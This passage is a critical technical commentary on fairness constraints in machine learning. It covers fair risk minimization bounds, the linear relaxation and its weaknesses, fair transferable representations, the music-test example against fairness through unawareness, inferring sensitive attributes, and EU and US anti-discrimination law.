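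Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended this in 2020 to numerical outcomes and attributes, such as course marks and age. The developer divides the outcome into K bands and the sensitive attribute into Q bands. Write L(k, q) for the average error on people in outcome band k and attribute band q. The model must satisfy

(1 / KQ²) × Σ |L(k, p) − L(k, q)| ≤ ε

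where the sum runs over every outcome band k and every pair of attribute bands p and q. With two outcomes, two groups and ε = 0, counting wrong decisions gives equalized odds. The bands embody a judgment about which differences matter. Oneto and colleagues suggest, for example, that it makes no sense to call a group of students mistreated over a gap of less than 5% of the range of marks.

Oneto and Chiappa mistakenly describe the simpler version's constraint on positive examples as equal false positive rates, though the 2018 paper describes it correctly. A wrong decision about someone whose true outcome is positive is a false negative, so the constraint equalizes false negative rates and does not restrict false positive rates.

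### What the theorem guarantees

A model that is accurate and fair on its training data might not be on new data. The main theorem limits both risks. It assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the population where the developer will use the model. It also assumes that the class of models is simple enough for training error to be close to true error for every model in the class at once. The largest likely difference between the two errors is B(n), where n is the number of training examples. For linear models of limited size, B(n) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

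The developer first loosens the fairness tolerance slightly, so that sampling noise is unlikely to exclude the best model that is truly fair. The chosen model then does at least as well as that one on the training data. Moving from training error to true error costs at most B(n) for each of the two models. In the 2018 version, with N people in total and n₀ and n₁ positive examples in the two groups, it follows that with high probability:

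- the model's true error is at most 2B(N) above that of the best fair model
- its true unfairness is at most ε + 2B(n₀) + 2B(n₁)

The model is statistically consistent, meaning that as the amount of data grows, it becomes about as accurate as the best fair model and as fair as the developer asked.

The fairness guarantee is much weaker than the accuracy guarantee for small groups. If a dataset has 10,000 people but only 100 positive examples from a minority, a bound proportional to 1/√n is ten times looser for that minority than for the whole sample. Dividing the data into many bands weakens the fairness guarantee further. Oneto and Chiappa remark that the bound shrinks like 1/√N because there are never more bands than people, but the fairness part shrinks at that rate only if the number of bands stays fixed and every band keeps gaining people.

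The theorem also assumes that someone can find the best model under the constraint. This is very hard when the error to minimize is the number of wrong decisions, because that number jumps whenever a score crosses the threshold and an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution.

### Replacing error rates with averages

Donini and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a linear relaxation. They code outcomes as +1 and −1, threshold the model's raw score f at zero, and replace each error in the constraint with (1 − Y × f)/2. They also replace the error that training minimizes with a smoother measure. These changes make the problem convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. When ε = 0, the new constraint for positive examples requires only that their average score be the same in each group.

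For a linear model, this amounts to changing the features. Suppose the model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and that, among positive examples, the first group's average features exceed the second group's by (2, 1). The average scores then differ by 2w₁ + w₂. Setting this to zero gives w₁ = −w₂/2, so the score becomes

w₂ × (x₂ − x₁/2)

The developer can replace both features with the single feature x₂ − x₁/2 and train any linear model on it. The groups' averages on the new feature differ by 1 − 2/2 = 0, so their average scores will be equal whatever weight the model learns. The drawback is that the model then has one feature to use instead of two.

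Donini and colleagues tested the constraint on five datasets. The table lists accuracy, followed by the gap between the groups' true positive rates, for nonlinear models that could use the sensitive attribute. The baseline is a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

| | Arrhythmia | COMPAS | Census income | German credit | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 79%, 0.14 | 76%, 0.18 | 84%, 0.18 | 74%, 0.12 | 82%, 0.45 |
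| Same, with settings chosen for fairness | 78%, 0.13 | 73%, 0.14 | 82%, 0.14 | 74%, 0.10 | 81%, 0.38 |
| Outputs adjusted after training | 74%, 0.07 | 71%, 0.08 | 82%, 0.11 | 71%, 0.11 | 75%, 0.14 |
| Fairness constraint in training | 79%, 0.03 | 73%, 0.05 | 81%, 0.01 | 73%, 0.05 | 80%, 0.07 |

The constraint gave the smallest gap on every dataset and lowered accuracy by at most three points. Donini and colleagues chose their model's settings by shortlisting those with at least 90% of the best accuracy and taking the fairest. The second row shows that this selection procedure alone achieved little. They used only datasets on which a classifier with settings chosen for fairness still had a gap above 0.1, so the table shows how well the method reduces a large gap, but not how often one arises.

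The change of features also worked with Lasso, a method that keeps only a few features. On half of the arrhythmia training data, it cut the gap from 0.15 to 0.03 while accuracy fell from 73% to 71%. Oneto and colleagues report that the general version also eased the conflict between accuracy and fairness on the community crime data and on the records of about 5,000 students at the University of Genoa.

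### When the averages mislead

Oneto and Chiappa fault most methods for matching averages instead of distributions, but then present one of their own that matches averages. They admit that matching more of the distribution would be "preferable" but say it would make the problem non-convex. That is a fair reason for a method that works during training, but it doesn't apply to adjusting finished scores, where matching whole distributions is mostly a matter of sorting. Adjusting scores this way equalizes groups' approval rates among all applicants. It can't equalize true positive rates in the same way, because nobody knows an applicant's true outcome at the time of the decision.

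*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) argues that the relaxation's weaknesses also arise in practice. The paper focuses on demographic parity but notes that the same problems affect equality of opportunity. Adding a constant to everyone's score leaves the difference between group averages unchanged, but it changes who gets approved. The paper illustrates this with a linear classifier and a shifted copy of it, which satisfy the relaxed constraint equally well but have different true disparities. The three-person groups above show the same problem, since lowering every score by 0.15 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.7.

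A second problem is that a flexible model can equalize the groups' average scores without equalizing their approval rates. Suppose each group has ten creditworthy applicants, and a model gives +1 to those it approves and −1 to those it rejects. It approves eight in the first group and four in the second, so the average scores are 0.6 and −0.2. The model can satisfy the constraint by raising one approved applicant's score in the second group from 1 to 9. Both averages are now 0.6, but the approval rates are still 80% and 40%.

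Lohaus and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a flexible model on 1,000 people from the census data. Tightening the fairness constraint reduced the disparity between groups only when they forced the model to be simple, and had no effect when they let it be complex.

Using averages is defensible because a developer can measure how misleading they are. Donini and colleagues prove that the true gap is at most the relaxed gap plus a quantity computable from the scores. In the example with ten applicants per group, that quantity is 0.4, equal to the hidden gap, so a developer who computed it would notice the problem. On their five datasets it was between 0.03 and 0.06, which suggests that the averages were not hiding much of a gap in their models.

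Lohaus and colleagues reply that the check comes too late, because training does not keep the quantity small and, once a model exists, the developer can measure its true disparity directly without a bound. This seems right. The small values are good evidence about those five datasets, but they do not guarantee that the quantity will be small on another dataset.

Their alternative still solves a convex problem but uses the true disparity to tune it. They add an approximate measure of disparity to the training objective and vary its weight, which moves the model from favoring one group to favoring the other. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true disparity changes continuously with the weight. It must therefore pass through zero, so a search can find a weight where it is close to zero. The resulting model is fair up to sampling error.

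### Equality by making people worse off

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell object that developers often reach parity by "levelling down", making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first rate to 70% would satisfy equality of opportunity, but doctors would miss more cancers in the first group and no fewer in the second. A lender that rejects everyone satisfies both strong demographic parity and equality of opportunity. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell would rather set minimum acceptable rates for every group and raise any rates that fall below them.

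One reply is that parity permits levelling down but does not require it. A hospital could bring both groups' detection rates to 90% by accepting more false alarms. If a college has a fixed number of places, any place that one group loses goes to someone else. The Wasserstein-2 barycenter leaves the population's average score unchanged, so gains elsewhere match one group's losses. But a higher score does not benefit a borrower who then defaults.

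The objection is therefore strongest where decisions do not compete for a fixed supply, as in medical diagnosis, and where developers look only at the gap between groups. In their main results, for example, Donini and colleagues report overall accuracy and the difference in true positive rates but not the rates themselves, so a fall in the gap from 0.18 to 0.01 could mean that the model approved more good candidates in one group or fewer in the other.

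## Fairness on new tasks and without the sensitive attribute

The methods in the previous section each produce a fair model for a single task, and the transport method can adjust a person's score only if that person's group is known. Oneto and Chiappa add one method for reusing part of a model on new tasks, and another for developers who are not allowed to use the sensitive attribute when making decisions.

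### How reuse can make a fair model unfair

Developers often fine-tune a trained model by keeping the part that turns raw data into a few features and retraining only the last step for a new task. Suppose a lender's model computes two features. Men and women have the same average on the first, but men have a higher average on the second. The lending model gives the second feature no weight, so men and women get the same average score. If a developer then uses both features to predict suitable credit limits, the new model may give the second a large positive weight, and men would then get higher limits on average.

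The chapter's remedy, from *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2019), is to learn one set of fair features from many tasks at once. Each feature is a weighted sum of the raw inputs, and the two groups must have the same average on each feature in every training task.

For example, suppose there are three inputs. In the first task, the groups' averages on them differ by (2, 1, 0), and in the second by (0, 1, 1). A feature u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃ has equal group averages in both tasks only if 2u₁ + u₂ = 0 and u₂ + u₃ = 0. One solution is

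x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃

Any linear model built on this feature will have equal average scores in both tasks, whatever weight it learns.

Training alternates between two steps. With the features fixed, the algorithm fits a separate linear model for each task. With those models fixed, it improves the features, subject to the constraint. A penalty on large weights encourages the tasks to share a small number of features. For a new task, the developer freezes the features and fits only a new linear model to them.

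The constraint becomes more restrictive as the number of tasks grows. If a third task had a gap of (0, 0, 1), u₃ would have to be zero, and then so would u₂ and u₁, leaving no feature. Oneto and Chiappa suggest allowing a small average gap in such cases. Like the linear relaxation, the method matches only averages, so approval rates can still differ.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes that the training tasks and the new task are independent draws from one common source. It measures unfairness by the squared distance between the two groups' average features. With high probability, the expected unfairness on a new task exceeds the average on the training tasks by at most a quantity that shrinks to zero as the number of tasks T grows. For r features and a failure probability of δ, that quantity is

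96 × ln(8r²/δ) / T + a second term that shrinks like 1/√T

The second term is smaller if the groups were already similar in the raw data.

This guarantee covers only the average new task, so a particular one could still be unfair. The bound is also too loose to use. For one of the paper's datasets, with 139 tasks and 22 inputs, the first term is about 7.8 at 95% confidence, but the squared distance can't exceed 4 under the theorem's assumptions. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take more than 10,000 tasks. The theorem gives a reason to expect fairness to transfer when there are many similar tasks, but it can't be used to certify a model trained on a realistic number of them.

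### Whether fairness transferred in the experiments

Oneto and colleagues tested the method on exam results from 139 London secondary schools, grades at the University of Genoa and film ratings from the website MovieLens, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained on all tasks but one (in the London data, each school is a task). They then froze the features, fitted the last step on 70% of the data from the remaining task and tested it on the other 30%.

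The table gives the error on the new task, then the unfairness, for models that could not use gender as an input. Unfairness here is the difference between the rates at which men and women receive each possible prediction, averaged over the predictions.

| | London schools | Genoa | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 18.36, 0.121 | 21.45, 0.105 | 33.33, 0.176 |
| Separate models with constraint | 19.43, 0.055 | 22.82, 0.045 | 35.45, 0.064 |
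| Shared features | 13.77, 0.088 | 15.60, 0.075 | 18.18, 0.128 |
| Shared features with constraint | 14.84, 0.022 | 16.97, 0.015 | 20.30, 0.016 |

Sharing features reduced both error and unfairness, and the constraint then removed most of the remaining unfairness but raised error by one or two points. Fairness did not transfer perfectly to new tasks. Unfairness on the training tasks was 0.011 for the London schools and 0.010 for Genoa, and on new tasks it doubled in one case and rose by half in the other.

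The closest competing method constrained the models' outputs instead of their features. On new tasks its unfairness was somewhat higher, between 0.021 and 0.032, but it made fewer errors on the Genoa and MovieLens data.

However, the results are unusually regular. In the London data, the constraint lowers unfairness by exactly 0.066 and raises error by 1.07 in all eight comparisons, whether the models are separate or shared, the tasks old or new, and gender available or not. In each of the other datasets, the fall in unfairness is also identical across all eight comparisons. Averages over 30 random runs would normally differ a little. Oneto and colleagues do not mention this pattern when they discuss their results. These effect sizes need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

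Some later evidence supports this. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2023) describes language models that learned two tasks together, with demographic data for only one of them. The fairness training carried over to the other task, and on three of four tasks the resulting models were fairer than models trained for fairness on that task alone. But learning two tasks together is easier than staying fair on a task that arrives later.

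### Why no representation is fair for every task

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, argue that the search for a representation that is fair everywhere is basically futile. Their first result concerns demographic parity when the population changes. Any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others will accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population made up only of those people, it accepts everyone from the first group and nobody from the second. The same representation can therefore be fair for one bank branch and very unfair for another with different applicants.

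Their second result concerns equalized odds and holds even if the population stays the same. Suppose a representation contains enough information to predict perfectly who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree. If every classifier built on it must satisfy equalized odds for both tasks, then the perfect loan classifier must also be fair as a predictor of degrees, and vice versa. Lechner and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the two tasks have the same labels or the groups have equal base rates in both tasks.

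These results do not contradict the chapter's theorem, which guarantees much less. The theorem covers tasks from a common source, while the first impossibility result allows any population. It also concerns average features, not the decisions of every possible classifier, and does not cover equalized odds. *Fair Representation* (2021) contains an intermediate positive result, that a representation can exactly satisfy seven fairness criteria when the known conflicts between them disappear, and approximately satisfy them otherwise.

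In practice, the dispute is about how similar the new task will be to the earlier ones. The experiments could not settle this, because a randomly chosen London school comes from the same source as the others. A college that uses its admissions model for a new program with different applicants can't assume that similarity, so it would have to measure fairness again.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a feature's effect on fairness depends on which other features the classifier uses. In an example with 12 people, adding a certain feature to one set of inputs raises the unfairness of the most accurate classifier from 0 to 1/3, while adding it to another set lowers unfairness from 1/6 to 0. Removing a feature, even the sensitive attribute, can therefore make a model less fair.

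### The music test

A common idea, in law and intuitively, is that a model is fair if it does not use the sensitive attribute A. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. One problem is that other features, such as neighborhood, can stand in for A. Oneto and Chiappa describe a subtler problem with an example from earlier work.

Music students take a test at the start of their degree and another at the end. The first test is biased against women and the second is fair. Let A be +1 for men and −1 for women, and let M be musical aptitude, which is independent of gender and has mean 0 and variance 1. The initial score is X = A + M and the final score is Y = M.

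Suppose a model predicts Y from X alone. The best linear prediction multiplies X by its covariance with Y (1) divided by its variance (2), which gives

Ŷ = X/2 = (A + M)/2

A man's prediction is therefore one point higher than that of a woman with the same aptitude, although their final scores will be equal. If the model can also use A, it can subtract the bias:

Ŷ = X − A = M

This prediction is fair and perfectly accurate, while the first has an average squared error of 1/2. The model needs A because the same initial score implies different aptitudes for women and men. For example, a score of 0 implies an aptitude of 1 for a woman and −1 for a man.

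In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) extend this result beyond linear models. Chiappa is a co-author, and the paper cites the chapter. It examines when the gap between groups' average predictions will be larger than the gap between their average outcomes. If training rewards a model for predicting the expected outcome, as squared error does, the best model with access to A does not widen the gap, because its predictions within each group average to that group's average outcome.

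Adding gender to the prediction can still leave some women worse off. In a pass/fail version of the music test, Ashurst and colleagues suppose that the first test fails 10% of talented women but no talented men. Adding gender then raises the predicted chance of success from 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the first test, but lowers it slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, for women who passed.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the model must output yes or no. In another of their examples, 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have mathematics degrees, and the rest studied statistics. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 points higher than women's. The most accurate yes-or-no model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, so the predicted pass rate is 60 points higher for men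 than for women.

The most important condition is that the outcomes are fair. If the final test had the same bias as the first, Y would equal X and the best prediction would be X, with or without A. Using A corrects bias in the model's inputs but not in the outcomes it is trying to predict.

### Guessing the attribute

Some rules let a developer use the sensitive attribute, A, in training but not when the model makes decisions. The developer could then use A only in the fairness constraint, but Oneto and Chiappa think this may waste useful information. They present a method from *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification* (Oneto, Elders and colleagues, 2018) that replaces A with a guess of its value.

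The developer first trains a model to predict the sensitive attribute A from the other features. Its prediction for each person then determines which group-specific model scores them. The developer trains the group-specific models together with a shared model, using a penalty to keep them close to it, so that a small group can benefit from everyone's data. A further constraint, the linear relaxation of equalized odds, makes the groups' average scores equal among people with the same outcome.

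The chapter only outlines the experimental results. If the guesses are accurate, the method keeps the benefits of group-specific models. If not, it acts like randomization, which improves the fairness measure. That improvement is a doubtful benefit, because some people are then scored by a model meant for another group.

The method also can't solve the music problem when X is the only feature. A woman with aptitude 1 and a man with aptitude −1 both score 0, so any guess of gender from X is the same for both, and so is the prediction. Guessing gender helps only if other features reveal it, and the method then comes closest to using gender itself.

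### Disparate treatment by proxy

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, which the chapter does not cite, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticize methods that use A in training to produce a model that does not take A as an input. They show that if other features correlate with A, such a model indirectly treats groups differently. It also discriminates within groups and generally loses more accuracy for the same parity than a model that takes A as an input.

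*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) illustrates the second point with applicants in computer science. A model can achieve demographic parity by favoring subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over more male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This policy is meant to help women, but it benefits men in human-computer interaction and disadvantages women in machine learning.

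Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that neural networks can learn this behavior without being designed to. The more strongly they forced a network toward demographic parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from its internal state. They also built a network with one output for the task and another for the protected attribute, then merged the two outputs. The merged network's decisions closely matched those of existing fair networks. They conclude that both kinds of network engage in disparate treatment and are probably unlawful in many situations in the US.

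The best reply is that the model applies one rule to everyone. Two people with the same features get the same score, whatever their actual race or gender, and Oneto and colleagues describe this as treating individuals equally. This does distinguish it from a model that takes A as an input. But most people would not call a rule neutral if it favored a neighborhood because of its racial makeup, even though such a rule also treats all the neighborhood's residents alike.

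### The best fair model when the group is unseen

Newer results suggest that the problem extends beyond the chapter's method. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, derive the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds. Without A as an input, this classifier still relies on the probability that a person belongs to each group. The most accurate fair model without A is therefore, in general, one that infers A.

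For demographic parity, the best classifier weights each group's score adjustment by the probability that the person belongs to that group, which is not how the chapter proposes to use the inference. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose score exceeds 0.5, and parity requires a bonus of 0.1 for one group and a penalty of 0.1 for the other. Two applicants have scores of 0.46. One has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group, so the adjustment is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 and the lender approves. The other has a 55% chance, so the adjustment is only 0.01 and the lender refuses. A method that guesses each person's group would give both applicants the full bonus and approve them.

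Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, reach a similar conclusion for numerical predictions. The best fair prediction depends on the ordinary prediction and on how strongly a person's features point to one group or the other. They report that using a guessed group in place of the real one generally fails to achieve parity, because matching predictions across the guessed groups does not match them across the real ones. On law school and community crime data, this approach balanced accuracy and fairness less well than their own method.

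They tested guesses for adjusting finished scores, not for training group-specific models, so this is only indirect evidence against the chapter's method. Still, a developer starting now would do better to use group probabilities than a single guess.

### What the law allows

The law treats using A to check or correct a model differently from using it to decide about a person. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk AI systems process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and they must keep the protected data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems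 and to the organizations that deploy them, in the package that led to the Act's 2026 amendments.

US law is stricter about decisions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans disparate treatment in employment. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who used a separate model for each group to score a hiring test would probably break that rule. If Lohaus and colleagues are right, using a guess of each applicant's group might break it too.

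The rules on disparate impact have weakened since 2025. Under Executive Order 14281, signed that April, federal agencies must give low priority to enforcing them. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights regulations for organizations that receive federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers under the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII. But US employers now have less reason to fear federal action over a gap between groups, while their risk of being sued for using the sensitive attribute A to close that gap has not fallen.
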